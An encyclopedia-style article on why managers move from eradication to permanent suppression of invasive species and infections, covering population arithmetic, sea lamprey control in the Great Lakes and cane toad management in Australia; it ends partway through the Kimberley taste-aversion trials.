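# Abandoning eradication for permanent suppression of established invaders and infections

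## Eradication, elimination and suppression: definitions and basic arithmetic

Eradication is the permanent removal of every individual of a species, or every case of an infection, from a whole area, so that control work can stop. Smallpox is the standard example among human diseases. Many other campaigns began with that aim, or could have, but did not end in eradication. People either kept trapping, poisoning, treating or filtering year after year with no expectation of finishing, or gave up and lived with the species or infection. The first outcome is usually called suppression, which means holding a population below a chosen level by repeated effort. Sea lampreys in the Great Lakes, cane toads in Australia, lionfish in the western Atlantic, zebra and quagga mussels in North America and malaria in much of the tropics all have histories of this kind, as do botnets, which are sets of infected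 devices that an operator commands remotely.

### The terms

For human disease, most of the current vocabulary goes back to the Dahlem Workshop of March 1997, a meeting on the science of eradication. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, set out its ladder of terms:

| Term | What people have achieved | Where | Must measures go on? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Illness or deaths down to a locally acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
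| Elimination of disease | No cases of the illness | A defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of infection | No infections with the agent | A defined area | Yes, to stop it coming back | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections, permanently | The world | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | No agent left in nature or in laboratories | Everywhere | No | None |

Tetanus shows why the second and third rows differ, because newborns can stop catching it while the microbe remains in the environment. For planning, the fourth column matters most. A country that has eliminated measles must keep vaccinating, and it can still lose its elimination status. In June 2026, CIDRAP's *Quick takes*, a news brief from the University of Minnesota, described the measles elimination status of the United States as in doubt. National elimination is nonetheless fairly common. According to WHO's *Progress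 against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026), 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease by June 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2020.

"Elimination" is an ambiguous term. Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) traced its history in *How absolute is zero?* and found two meanings, ending transmission within some boundary and reducing the disease below some threshold. The World Health Organization (WHO) has used the threshold sense for leprosy (under one case per 10,000 people) and tuberculosis (under one per million). A country can meet either target while the infection still passes from person to person, so meeting it amounts to successful suppression. The US CDC published one group's proposal to replace the word with "regional eradication", a phrase the virologist Frank Fenner had called an oxymoron because the pathogen can always return from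 elsewhere. The narrower sense of elimination, ending local transmission in one country or region while the disease persists outside it, is the useful one here.

Biologists who deal with invasive animals and plants draw the boundary differently, and can count clearing a single island or lake as eradication. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study by Bomford and O'Brien from the mid-1990s, also requires the campaign to have a time limit, which the medical definitions do not. Bomford and O'Brien call a campaign with no end point "de facto continuing control".

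*A proposed unified framework to describe the management of biological invasions* (Robertson, Mill and colleagues, 2020) kept that definition and named the states that fall short of it. Suppression lowers a population's numbers or its range. Because breeding animals remain, people typically have to repeat the work indefinitely, except in some cases of biological control, where an introduced natural enemy keeps the numbers down unaided. Containment stops a breeding population from spreading. "Complete reproductive removal" means that managers keep an area clear of breeding animals, although stragglers continue to arrive. It is the nearest thing in ecology to elimination of a disease. Robertson and colleagues give the example of the American mink in north-east Scotland, where trappers remove the animals that wander in from neighbouring land.

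Vague terms can cost money. Icelandic has only two words for managing an established species, one for eradication and one for every other kind of intervention. Robertson and colleagues blame the broad second term for subsidies to mink hunters, which have cost more than $21 million since 1958 and achieved only local suppression.

### Growth against removal

People can eradicate a population only if they remove its members faster than it replaces them, at every density down to the last pair, and if newcomers stop arriving.

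Suppose a population doubles every year without hunting. A thousand animals become two thousand. If hunters then take 60% of them, 800 remain, and a year later 640. If hunters take 40%, 1,200 remain and the population is still growing. The break-even share is one half. If a population multiplies by λ each year and people remove a share *p* of it, next year's number is λ(1 − *p*) times this year's, and it falls only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/λ. At exactly the break-even share, the hunters kill a thousand animals every year and the population stays at a thousand. The ecologist Graeme Caughley, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, thought that most eradication attempts had turned into similar "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

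Real growth rates vary widely. Bomford and O'Brien collected estimates for culled populations of 86% a year for feral pigs, 75% for feral goats and about 20% for feral horses. By the formula, hunters must remove a little under half of the pigs each year to stop growth, but only a sixth of the horses. *On rate of increase (r)*, a study of wild rabbits, foxes and house mice in Australia, estimated that stopping growth at its maximum rate requires removing 65% of foxes and 97% of mice a year. Fox controllers often already removed more than this, but the shares required for mice and rabbits could be higher than any achieved in the field. Age at first breeding explains much of the difference between species. Hone, Duncan and Forsyth, in *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, found across 64 species that the later females start to breed, the smaller the share that must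 be removed, though the estimate for any one species is imprecise.

The words "at every density" matter because growth tends to speed up as numbers fall, since survivors have more food and room. On Raoul Island, off New Zealand, hunters needed twelve years to get rid of the feral goats, during which the vegetation recovered and the remaining goats doubled their birth rate. The hunters then had to take twice the share of the herd just to keep it shrinking, and the remaining goats had learned to avoid both them and their dogs. Very sparse populations do sometimes die out unaided, because individuals fail to find mates or have a run of bad luck. Bomford and O'Brien would not rely on this, because nobody knows the critical number for most pests and a single fertile pair may be enough for a recovery.

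An average removal rate also doesn't show whether some animals face no risk of removal. If some animals inherit a wariness of traps, trapping kills the others and leaves the wary ones to breed. This is why the New Zealand institute Landcare Research puts the rule that every animal must be at risk first, ahead of the rule that animals must be killed faster than they are replaced. On New Zealand's Kapiti Island, putting every possum at risk took a combination of trapping, poison and trained dogs.

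Even where all these conditions hold, the last individuals are much harder to find than the first. If a day's search finds 1% of the animals present, hunters find ten a day when a thousand remain but only one every ten days when ten remain, and the last animal takes a hundred days on average. The effort was greater still on Raoul, an island of under 3,000 hectares, where Bomford and O'Brien report 1,000 hunter days for the final goat and $10,000 for each of the last five. "Judas" goats, which wear radio collars and lead hunters to the stragglers they join, can make the search easier, but the method fails with less sociable species like pigs. By this stage the damage has almost vanished, and with it the motive to pay, and no one can be sure that the last animal found was the last one left. The last cases of a disease are similarly hard to eliminate. Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches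 All-Time Low* (2026) recorded only ten human cases worldwide in 2025, and the campaign against the parasite was still running. As the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes pointed out, an operation that kills 99% of its target has failed as an eradication, however well it has done as control. A population that doubles yearly makes up such a loss in under seven years.

### Newcomers

Immigration can undo a complete removal. Bomford and O'Brien cite a count of 27 "successful" insect eradications in California, 15 of them of a single species, the oriental fruit fly. The screwworm, a fly whose maggots feed on living animals, is a more recent example. The United States cleared it in the twentieth century, but in June 2026 another of CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported 12 confirmed infestations there, 11 of them in Texas.

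The arithmetic of newcomers is easiest with infections. Let R, the reproduction number, be the average number of new infections that each infection produces. If R is below 1, every chain of infection eventually dies out. But suppose that R is 0.8 and that travellers bring in 10 new cases in each generation, a generation being the time from one infection to those it causes. Each generation then contains 0.8 times the previous one, plus 10. Starting from 1,000 cases, the numbers run 810, 658, 536 and so on, reach about 152 after ten generations, and level off at 50, the one number that reproduces itself, since 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50. Starting from zero, they climb to the same 50. With *m* newcomers per generation, the steady level is

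*m* / (1 − R).

Cohen and colleagues reached the same result by following a single imported case. It causes R local cases on average, and those cause R² more, so the total number of local cases is R + R² + R³ + … = R/(1 − R). At R = 0.8, each import leads to four local cases, so ten imports lead to forty local cases and a total of fifty.

The level rises very steeply as R nears 1. Ten newcomers sustain 20 cases at R = 0.5 and 50 at 0.8, but 100 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.95. When a control programme keeps R just below 1, its caseload can therefore double after a lapse that would be hard to notice in any single month. If R is 1 or above, there is no such steady level, and the infection spreads until something else limits it.

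Cohen and colleagues used the formula to argue that zero local malaria is practically out of reach for a country with many infected visitors. Even at R = 0.25, which is very good control, 1,000 imported cases a year lead to more than 300 local ones. The United States, with about 1,200 imported cases a year, had 63 small outbreaks between 1957 and 2003. Countries that have eliminated malaria have done better than the hypothetical example. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found records of 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 local ones in 30 such countries. Those totals imply an R of about 0.02. The separate yearly estimates averaged about 0.04, mostly because of a few large outbreaks. Imported cases therefore rule out a permanent zero, but they lead to very few local cases where R is low enough.

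If no more cases are imported, the fifty cases at R = 0.8 become forty in the next generation, then thirty-two, and after about eighteen generations fewer than one remains on average. This is why the definitions differ in the area they cover. Goats can be eradicated from a single island because the sea can keep them from returning once hunters have cleared it, but few countries can keep out infected travellers, so a human disease has to be eradicated worldwide.

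### Four substitutes for eradication

How often people can meet these conditions is disputed. Bomford and O'Brien knew of no well-established introduced vertebrate that had been eradicated from a continent, and they judged that the plan should usually be continuing control. The record on islands has always been better and is improving. The New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* describes a fast-growing list of successes on larger and larger islands and in some mainland areas. Dowdle similarly argued that a disease that looks impossible to eradicate today may not be once someone has a better tool. A decision to give up on eradication can therefore reflect the limits of present methods.

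Some people would keep eradication as the official aim even where it is unattainable, because they think effort wanes without it, and New Zealand law took this approach for its national parks. Bomford and O'Brien objected that this ignores costs and benefits. Managers who drop the aim have four alternatives, and most programmes combine them.

Reducing numbers across the whole infested area is the most direct approach. How well it works depends on how much harm falls as density falls, which varies from case to case. If a tenth of the original population does a tenth of the damage, every cull reduces the damage, but if a few predators are enough to wipe out a rare bird, a 90% cull may achieve nothing. Robertson and colleagues therefore ask managers to work out this relationship before they set a target.

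Managers can instead protect selected places and leave the rest. The Ecological Society of America's *Limiting invasive species may be a better goal than eliminating them* (2021) presents the best-known version, which the ecologists Stephanie Green and Edwin Grosholz call functional eradication. Managers keep the invader's density in priority locations below the level that damages the ecosystem, and spend the savings on protecting more locations. Despite its name, this is suppression. The invader still breeds nearby, so every protected site has its own *m* in the formula above, which is probably large.

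A different approach leaves the invader alone and protects its victims, or whatever else people value, from harm. Robertson and colleagues call this impact adaptation. Foresters put covers on young trees that animals would graze, and breeders select resistant strains of a vulnerable species. Compensation for losses also counts, although it only shifts the loss to whoever pays. These measures are attractive because they don't require finding the last invader, or any invader. But they don't reduce the invader's numbers, and anything nobody thought to protect remains exposed.

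Lastly, managers can hold a border, either around the infested area to keep the invader in or around a clean area to keep it out. The costs at Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales are typical. A quick baiting campaign, costing about $18,000, appeared to clear foxes from 20,400 hectares to protect the mallee fowl, a rare ground-nesting bird. Baiting the margins to stop young foxes from returning then cost about $16,000 a year, with no end date, and some still got in.

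All four leave the invader or infection in existence, and all four last only as long as someone maintains them, except in occasional cases of self-sustaining biological control. Bomford and O'Brien accordingly described control as bringing continuing damage and continuing expense, with eradication alone offering lasting freedom from both. An advocate of functional eradication could fairly reply that where the damage has become too small to notice, people have regained nearly everything they wanted. Who is right depends partly on how quickly the population regrows when effort lapses and how much permanent effort costs. The underlying disagreement is over whether permanent suppression counts as recovery from an invasion or only as a tolerable substitute for it.

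## Sea lamprey in the Great Lakes

The sea lamprey is a jawless, eel-shaped Atlantic fish that feeds on the blood and body fluids of other fish. It spread through the Great Lakes of North America in the early twentieth century, and since the late 1950s the United States and Canada have poisoned its larvae almost every year. Lamprey numbers are now roughly a tenth of their peak, and the programme has no end date.

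### The invasion and the first response

Niagara Falls once kept lampreys out of the four lakes upstream of Lake Ontario. Bijman (2025), in *The Sea Lamprey (Petromyzon marinus) Invasion*, attributes their spread past the falls to alterations to the Welland Canal, finished in 1919, which changed the flow of water and opened a route to Lake Erie. Biologists reported a spawning run in Lake Erie in 1932, and by 1938 lampreys had reached Lake Superior.

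The lake trout fishery collapsed soon afterwards. The catch had averaged 6.6 million kilograms a year, but by 1950 it had halved, with almost nothing coming from Lakes Michigan and Huron. Lake Superior's fishery failed by 1960. Caroffino and Siefkes (2026), in *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback*, put the eventual fall in trout catches at 98%. The lampreys' share of the blame is disputed. A Michigan fisheries official told Congress in 1949 that lampreys looked like the chief factor, but that there was room for doubt. The environmental historian Nancy Langston has since argued that overfishing and pollution had already seriously harmed the trout, and Bijman describes the lamprey as a scapegoat for both. Killing lampreys did not immediately restore the trout. Hatcheries released millions of young trout after control began, but biologists in the 1970s were still asking why no large population had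 formed.

The campaign began with a congressional resolution in 1946 that authorised ten years of work towards "the elimination and eradication of the sea lamprey population", but the officials in charge seem never to have expected to achieve this. As Jones and Adams (2021) recount in *Eradication of Sea Lampreys from the Laurentian Great Lakes is Possible*, the director of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, Albert Day, told Congress in 1951 that he was careful to say "control" because he did "not honestly believe that we can eliminate the animal". His staff then had only mechanical and electrical weirs, which block or kill adults on their way upstream. In 1954 the United States and Canada signed a treaty creating the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which has coordinated lamprey control ever since.

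### Why the poison works

Biologists at a field station on Lake Huron spent eight years looking for a chemical that would kill lampreys and spare other fish. They screened nearly 6,000 by the usual count, although published figures range from over 4,000 to over 6,600. In 1958 they chose 3-trifluoromethyl-4-nitrophenol, or TFM, which disrupts the process by which cells turn food into usable energy. Lampreys are far more sensitive to it than most fish are, but it can also harm other species. *The lampricide 3-trifluoromethyl-4-nitrophenol causes temporary metabolic disturbances in juvenile lake sturgeon* reports one such effect in a native fish.

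TFM is practical because the lamprey's life cycle lets crews treat streams instead of whole lakes. Larvae hatch in streams and burrow into soft sediment, where they filter food from the water for three to six years. They then change into parasites, swim down to the lake and feed on fish for 12 to 18 months. Each can kill up to 18 kilograms of fish in that time. They then swim up a stream, spawn once and die. At any time, therefore, most living lampreys are small, defenceless larvae concentrated in streambeds, with several years' offspring in the same place.

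Larvae also occupy few of the streams. Lake Superior has 1,566 tributaries, but only 175 have ever had larvae on record and only 62 need treatment every three to five years, according to Barber and Van Kempen in *Sea Lamprey Control in the Great Lakes*, the control agencies' annual report for 2025. Crews can wait that long because larvae from eggs laid just after a treatment mostly stay put for at least three years. If crews return in time, they kill the larvae before they have bitten any fish. Across all five lakes, crews treat about 120 of some 500 infested streams in a normal year.

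Crews aim for a TFM concentration 1.2 to 1.5 times the lowest that kills lampreys, and on long rivers they add more downstream to make up for dilution. *Use of physiological knowledge to control the invasive sea lamprey (Petromyzon marinus)* explains that less TFM is needed in more acidic water, because a larger share of it takes a form that passes easily through living membranes, and that a stream's acidity can change sharply between day and night. TFM would disperse in the still water near river mouths, so crews there drop granules that release a second poison, Bayluscide, at the bottom.

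TFM kills about 93% of the larvae in a treated stream, and granular Bayluscide kills about 75% of those in the area where it is applied. Stream conditions can lower these rates. In 2025 crews treated the Nemadji River, which flows into Lake Superior, when it was at a historic low, and the poison failed in one whole branch. On the nearby Potato River they had to repeat the previous year's treatment because larvae had survived in its springs and backwaters.

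### Barriers, traps and sterile males

Low dams keep adult lampreys from reaching much of the habitat. The agencies operated 73 lamprey barriers in 2025, 48 of them purpose-built. Siefkes, the Commission's control director, said in the talk *Sea Lamprey Control* that without barriers, lampreys could infest more than 31,000 extra miles of stream, which would cost over $17 million a year to treat. But barriers also stop native fish, and many people want old dams removed. Engineers are working on FishPass, a passage that would sort fish and let only the desirable ones through.

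Traps catch about 40,000 adults a year, mainly so that biologists can estimate numbers. Staff also release sterile males, which can mate but not father living young, so the females that choose them waste their only spawning. The agencies used this method for years on the St Marys River, which joins Lakes Superior and Huron, but gave it up after 2011 because nobody could establish how much it was adding to the other controls. *A decade-long study demonstrates that a population of invasive sea lamprey...* (Johnson, Lewandoski and colleagues, 2024) has since reported that the method can control one population.

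The Commission now groups such methods in a supplemental control programme that runs to 2029. Its staff are testing combinations of devices on streams where lampricide and barriers work poorly, with several streams for each combination. Some steer adults into traps with scents, including a lamprey alarm odour that repels them and a pheromone that attracts them. Others use screens or rock ramps. The goal for each is to remove at least half of the adults.

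Experience from the 1990s is a reason to test alternatives to lampricide before relying on them. Early that decade, the Commission set out to use less lampricide, partly because the public was uneasy about pesticides and partly because the alternatives looked promising. *Advances in the use of lampricides to control sea lampreys* records that the agencies had cut TFM use by 36% by 1999. The alternatives did not compensate for the reduction, and both lamprey numbers and wounds on trout rose.

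### How many lampreys are acceptable

The Commission based its suppression targets on past damage. Treska, Ebener and colleagues (2021), in *Setting and tracking suppression targets for sea lampreys in the Great Lakes*, explain that managers used wounds on lake trout as a proxy for harm to the fishery. For most of the lakes, managers consider five fresh or healing wounds per 100 large trout tolerable. For Lakes Superior, Michigan and Erie, they found the five-year period when wounding was closest to that rate (1994 to 1998 in Lake Superior) and set the target at the average number of lampreys in those years. Lake Ontario's target follows the same method with a stricter standard of two fresh wounds per 100 trout. Lake Huron had no such period, so its target is a quarter of the average number of lampreys from 1989 to 1993.

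The count is an index. Biologists mark and recapture spawning adults in 29 streams and add up the estimates for each lake. The index leaves out most infested streams, and Lake Superior's whole population is about 4.6 times its index. With the agencies' multiplier for each lake, the estimated total for all five lakes is roughly 380,000 adults in 2025 and 280,000 in 2026. The mid-century peak was nearly 2.5 million, according to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Noxious Sea Lampreys Took Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic, New Study Finds* (2025).

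The table combines the 2025 report with 2024 figures from Siefkes and 2026 figures from *Sea Lamprey population down in Great Lakes except Lake Erie* (Sarnia News Today, 2026).

| Lake | Target index | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Wounds per 100 trout, 2024 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 10,421 | 55,551 | 40,610 | 29,767 | 8.1 (5) |
| Michigan | 20,526 | 24,799 | 21,273 | 20,211 | 2.8 (5) |
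| Huron | 31,274 | 39,974 | 44,591 | 29,602 | 6.1 (5) |
| Erie | 3,263 | 870 | 803 | 923 | 15.8 (5) |
| Ontario | 14,065 | 22,374 | 11,584 | 7,281 | 2.6 (2) |

Four lakes met their sea lamprey targets in 2026, but Lake Superior still had nearly three times its target number. The agencies prefer three-year averages because numbers fluctuate from year to year, and by that measure Lakes Michigan and Huron also remain above target.

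Lake Erie is unusual because its lampreys number barely a quarter of the target, yet its trout had three times the tolerable number of wounds. The wound rate depends on the number of trout as well as the number of lampreys, which is one reason managers wanted a second measure that did not depend on the trout. The index could also omit lampreys that grow up in waters nobody traps. Either way, a lake can meet its abundance target while its fish still have more wounds than the target was meant to allow.

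### The lapse of 2020 and 2021

Most of the control work stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Large treatments require crews from both countries, and the border was closed to ordinary travel. Great Lakes Now (2022) reported that crews completed 26 of the 93 stream treatments scheduled for that year and 6 of the 11 in standing water. Commission spokesman Marc Gaden told Ontario Out of Doors that crews completed about a third of the normal programme in 2020 and about 75% in 2021.

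Managers could not measure the effect of the treatments missed in 2020 until about two years later. A larva that survived that summer because no crew came might have changed into a parasite the same year, fed in the lake through 2021 and entered a trap only when it returned to spawn in 2022. Younger larvae took longer to mature and return.

*Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic corresponds to rapid increase* (Marcy-Quay, Lewandoski and colleagues, 2025) compared lamprey numbers and wounds before and after control was reduced. Adults increased across the basin. According to MeatEater's *Study Finds that COVID Gave Lamprey an Upper Hand in Great Lakes*, the index in Lake Superior rose from about 25,000 to about 65,000. In Lake Ontario, which had lost the most treatment, it rose from about 5,000 to a peak of 60,000.

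The damage to fish was less uniform. Across the basin, Marcy-Quay and colleagues found only a weak association between reduced control and wounds on lake trout, the measure on which the targets are based. Their new measure for Lake Ontario, which covers several species, did rise, and wounds on Chinook and coho salmon there increased more than tenfold. The Commission's press release said wounding had "skyrocketed", which describes Lake Ontario's salmon much more accurately than the basin's lake trout. A possible explanation for the difference is that lampreys had plenty of other fish to attack, so counting wounds on lake trout alone missed much of the harm.

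The lapse has obvious flaws as an experiment, since nobody randomly chose which lakes would lose their treatments and other conditions changed too. But the biggest rise came where control had fallen furthest, and after the delay expected from the life cycle. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce both. Caroffino and Siefkes give an estimated economic loss of nearly $90 million for Lake Ontario and nearly $270 million for all the lakes, more than ten times the whole programme's annual cost.

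Recovery took longer than the lapse in treatment. SooToday reported that in 2024, with treatment back at its normal level, trappers still caught 8,619 more adults than the average for 2017 to 2019. Outdoor News' *Report shows invasive sea lamprey abundance returning to pre-pandemic levels* puts the 2025 catch at 37,800, just under that average. In Lake Superior, however, the effects may not be over. Managers there declared lake trout "fully restored" in 2024. Two years later, Wisconsin cut its permitted trout harvest around the Apostle Islands by 15%, after the state's estimate of trout numbers fell from about 835,000 in 2020 to 530,000 in 2025. In Great Lakes Now's *Lake trout harvest in Lake Superior scaled back* (2026), the state's fisheries supervisor, Brad Ray, attributes a near-tripling of trout deaths to lampreys and the missed treatments. He also says that too few young trout are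 growing to catchable size and that nobody yet knows why, so lampreys may not be the only cause of the decline.

### Whether eradication is possible

For sixty years most managers assumed they could not eradicate the lamprey, and no one had formally checked. Jones and Adams tested this assumption by estimating α, the number of adults each spawning lamprey leaves in the next generation when lampreys are scarce. This is λ from the earlier arithmetic, counted per generation instead of per year, so the break-even share is 1 − 1/α.

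They estimated α twice. Counts of adults from all five lakes between 1994 and 2019 gave an α of 2.43 and a break-even share of 59%, with a wide uncertainty range of 34% to 76%. Crews were using lampricide throughout those years, so this share is the extra removal needed on top of existing control. A simulation of Lake Michigan's streams without lampricide gave an α of 9.92 and a break-even share of 90%, which counts all control together. The two results are compatible. If lampricide already removes about three quarters of each generation, removing 59% of the remaining quarter brings the total to 90%.

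Jones and Adams thought both shares were attainable, so they had to explain why any lampreys remain. Lake Michigan has about 100,000 adults. In the simulation, the population without control is 5.5 million, so control seems to have reduced it by 98%. Even compared with an estimate of at least 1.3 million lampreys before control began, the reduction is 92%. They suggest that some larvae survive because they live where lampricide can't reach them. Groundwater seeping into a streambed can protect them, as can deep or still water. In the St Clair River, upstream of Lake Erie, larvae are spread so thinly over such a large area that treating them would be very expensive or impossible.

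The 98% is weaker evidence for such refuges than it looks, because it compares the sizes of two populations, whereas the 90% is a share of each generation. In the same equation, removing 89.5% of every generation would also hold the population about 98% below its natural level indefinitely, without eradicating it. Still, the refuges clearly exist, and they break the rule that every breeding animal must be at risk, which more TFM in the usual streams would not fix.

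New arrivals are a smaller obstacle, provided that the campaign covers all five lakes at once. Lampreys colonised the whole basin within about two decades, so clearing one lake would achieve little, but Jones and Adams found little evidence that any still arrive from the Atlantic. They suggest using genetic control to reach the refuges, for example by releasing lampreys with an inherited trait that skews the sex ratio of their offspring. Adults choose a stream by the scent of the larvae already in it rather than returning to the one where they hatched, so each lake has a single interbreeding population and the trait should spread to places that crews can't treat.

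No one has such a lamprey ready to release, which is the simplest reason managers still suppress. Cost is another reason, because the savings from stopping control would come decades after the spending. Any comparison of the two depends heavily on how much weight people give to distant benefits, and nobody has formally made one. Adams, Birceanu and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-offs between suppression and eradication of sea lampreys from the Great Lakes*, suspect that the greatest difficulty would be social, political and legal. They suggest preparing for a time when public opposition to pesticides and dams pushes managers towards genetic methods anyway. Jones told Great Lakes Now (2020) that his paper was "mostly just a provocation", meant to get people to take the idea seriously.

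There is also a case for stronger suppression short of eradication. McLaughlin, Adams and Almeida (2021), in *Control and Conservation of Lampreys Beyond 2020*, cite research indicating that lamprey numbers were somewhat above the economic injury level, the density at which further control stops being worth its cost. If that is right, the programme was suppressing lampreys too little even before the effects of the pandemic appeared.

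### Resistance to lampricide

Lamprey control depends on TFM continuing to work. Each treatment kills most larvae but leaves a few, and if an inherited trait helped any of them survive, decades of treatment will favour it. In *Rapid resistance to pesticide control is predicted to evolve*, Christie, Sepúlveda and Dunlop (2019) simulated 20 streams, with the most infested treated each year, and introduced a single adult carrying one gene for complete resistance. Resistance usually took over within 40 to 80 years. It took about 30 years when 30% of streams were treated annually, and between 51 and 109 years with lighter treatment. Real crews treat roughly a quarter of infested streams each year and have done so for more than six decades.

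The mixing of adults between streams would help spread resistance as well as a genetic control. In the simulation, resistant larvae had reached 70% of streams after 15 years, compared with 5% when lampreys bred mostly near home. Resistance would also be very difficult to detect early. Ten years after the first resistant adult appeared, a survey of 50,000 larvae would have had only about a one in ten chance of including a resistant one.

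It is uncertain whether sea lampreys have begun to evolve resistance to TFM. Toxicity tests over 57 years show no rise in the dose needed to kill half of a sample of larvae, but the tests were small and would probably have missed anything short of widespread resistance. A later genetic study, *Incipient resistance to an effective pesticide results from genetic adaptation*, reported early signs of resistance. The simulation could predict resistance too early, because it assumes that one gene is enough. If resistance needs many genes of small effect, it could arrive tens of generations later. Untreated refuges would also slow resistance by letting lampreys without it survive, so the places that hinder eradication may be keeping TFM effective for longer.

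Christie and colleagues recommend developing poisons that work differently from TFM, and they raise the possibility of treating fewer streams in the meantime. In their model, heavy treatment reduced lamprey numbers more at first but led to resistance sooner, and the total number of parasites over 150 years was about the same as with lighter treatment. After the lapse of 2020 and 2021, few managers are likely to choose lighter treatment. They also could not count on a pause to make TFM effective again once it had failed. When resistance did not reduce the number of offspring in the model, resistant larvae were still about as numerous a hundred years after treatment stopped.

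## Cane toads in Australia

The cane toad is a large, poisonous toad native to Central and South America. Scientists working for the sugar industry brought it to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles, and its descendants now number in the hundreds of millions. Australian governments spent more than twenty years looking for a way to control it across the continent. Around 2010 they gave up and now concentrate on helping native predators survive alongside it.

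### The release and the spread

Australia's cane toads descend from a shipment usually counted as 102 animals. Scientists released the offspring around Gordonvale, a sugar town in north Queensland, to eat the beetles that damage sugar cane, but nobody has shown that the toads helped. Gurn (2025), in *Are we winning the war on cane toads?*, writes that they had no discernible effect on beetle numbers. According to the Australian Government's national plan for dealing with toads, *Threat abatement plan for the biological effects, including lethal toxic ingestion* (2011), nobody ever determined the effect because farmers soon turned to chemical pesticides.

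For the first few decades the toads spread at about 10 km a year. In the tropical Northern Territory the front sped up to about 55 km a year, and in 2009 it crossed into Western Australia. In cooler New South Wales the toads advance only 3 to 4 km a year, though some are occasionally carried farther in loads of produce or landscaping material. *Choose your meals carefully*, a study of what monitor lizards will eat, puts the occupied area at over 1.2 million square kilometres. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology* cites an estimate of about 8,000 toads per square kilometre in established populations.

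Most of the harm comes from predators eating toads. Australia has no native toads, so its predators had never encountered these toxins, and many die within minutes of trying to swallow one. Yellow-spotted monitors, a species of large lizard, have declined by more than 90% in many invaded areas, and some populations of freshwater crocodiles have declined by more than 70%. The northern quoll, a small marsupial carnivore, has disappeared from some places. But the government knew of no species that toads had driven extinct, and it rated their other effects, such as competition for food and shelter, as mostly minor.

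### Why removal failed

A female cane toad can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time. If one egg in 500 became an adult, a pair could produce 60 adults from a single clutch, a thirtyfold increase, and people would have to remove 29 of every 30 toads to stop the population growing. Real survival varies and is often far lower, particularly where tadpoles are crowded. Culling reduces that crowding, so more of the remaining tadpoles survive, and catching most of the toads in a pond may make little difference a year later.

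Predators limit cane toads less than they would a native frog, because the toads are poisonous at every stage of life. Toxin levels are high in the eggs, fall as the tadpoles grow, are lowest when the tadpoles turn into toads, and then rise quickly. The weakly poisonous stage is too short for predators to reduce toad numbers much, although conservationists later found a use for it.

The speed of the front makes removal harder still. Western Australia's conservation department, DBCA, describes the first arrivals as large, long-legged and mostly male, with breeding toads following six to twelve months later. A team that spends a season clearing one valley could find that the front has moved 50 km further on and that new toads are arriving from areas already colonised. The most promising example of removal is Port Macquarie in New South Wales, where a decade of work may have cleared the toads.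 That population was isolated, so few new toads arrived, and it lived near the cold limit of the species' range, where the climate is poor for breeding.

Only a biological control agent that spread by itself seemed able to keep up with the toads. Of the $20.1 million the federal government spent on cane toads between 1986 and 2009, $11.1 million went to biological control. Researchers first looked for natural enemies in South America. CSIRO, the national science agency, then tried to modify a virus so that infected tadpoles would not develop properly. Any such agent would have to spare Australia's native frogs and preferably never reach the Americas, where the cane toad is native.

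An independent review in 2008 found that the researchers lacked an acceptable virus to carry the modification, and that it was hard to make tadpoles mount the immune response meant to disrupt their development. Even if both problems could be solved, the reviewers expected great difficulty getting a release approved, since there was no national or international plan for managing the risks of a self-spreading modified organism. The government stopped funding the project.

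### The official change of aim

The Australian Government's March 2010 draft plan for cane toads stated that "Eradication of cane toads is not currently possible". The final version, published in 2011 with contents valid as at September 2010, kept that sentence. Both versions also ruled out containing the toads on a continental scale. Officials added that any new technology would arrive after the toads had reached the limits of their range, however much anyone invested. Five years before the draft, the environment minister had listed cane toads as a key threat to wildlife but decided that a national plan would not be an efficient response.

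The two versions give different reasons for the new approach. In the draft, officials cited the failure to find a broad-scale control and research indicating that toads did less harm than expected and that some native species adapted quickly. The final version mentions only the lack of a biological control at this point. The omitted research makes living with toads look partly like a reasonable choice rather than just a defeat.

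The 2011 plan protects the few native species whose populations suffer badly from toads, instead of trying to reduce toads everywhere. Its list of high-impact species includes quolls, monitors, bluetongue skinks, northern death adders, king brown snakes, freshwater crocodiles in dry country, and a tapeworm that lives in spotted pythons. The government recommended trapping toads, removing them by hand and fencing small areas where these species live. It also gave priority to toad-free islands. By then, conservationists in the Northern Territory had established quolls on two of these islands as insurance against losses on the mainland, but had not tried to return any to their old habitats.

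### How predators learn to avoid toads

The main new tool is conditioned taste aversion, which relies on the tendency of many animals to avoid a food that once made them sick. Conservationists offer a predator either a live young toad, which contains too little toxin to kill it, or a bait made from toad meat and a chemical that causes nausea. After the predator becomes ill and recovers, it associates the smell and taste of toads with the illness and avoids the large adults that arrive later. In some species, the aversion lasts many months after a single bad meal.

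The timing is important because an untrained predator's first toad is likely to be one of the big adults at the front. The choice of bait depends on the species. Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2016) found in *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards* that live toads protected monitors better than treated baits did. Quolls will eat sausages made from toad meat. DBCA drops these from aircraft just ahead of the front, in chosen "enclaves" from which surviving predators might later recolonise the surrounding country.

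### The trials in the Kimberley

The best field evidence comes from the Kimberley, in the far north of Western Australia. In an early trial, researchers and Indigenous rangers fitted monitor lizards with radio transmitters and trained some of them by giving them small toads before the invasion front arrived. Half of the trained lizards avoided eating toads through the end of the 18-month study, according to the NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub (2016). Country Needs People's *Indigenous rangers and scientists teach reptiles to avoid toads* reports that only one of 31 untrained lizards lived longer than 110 days.

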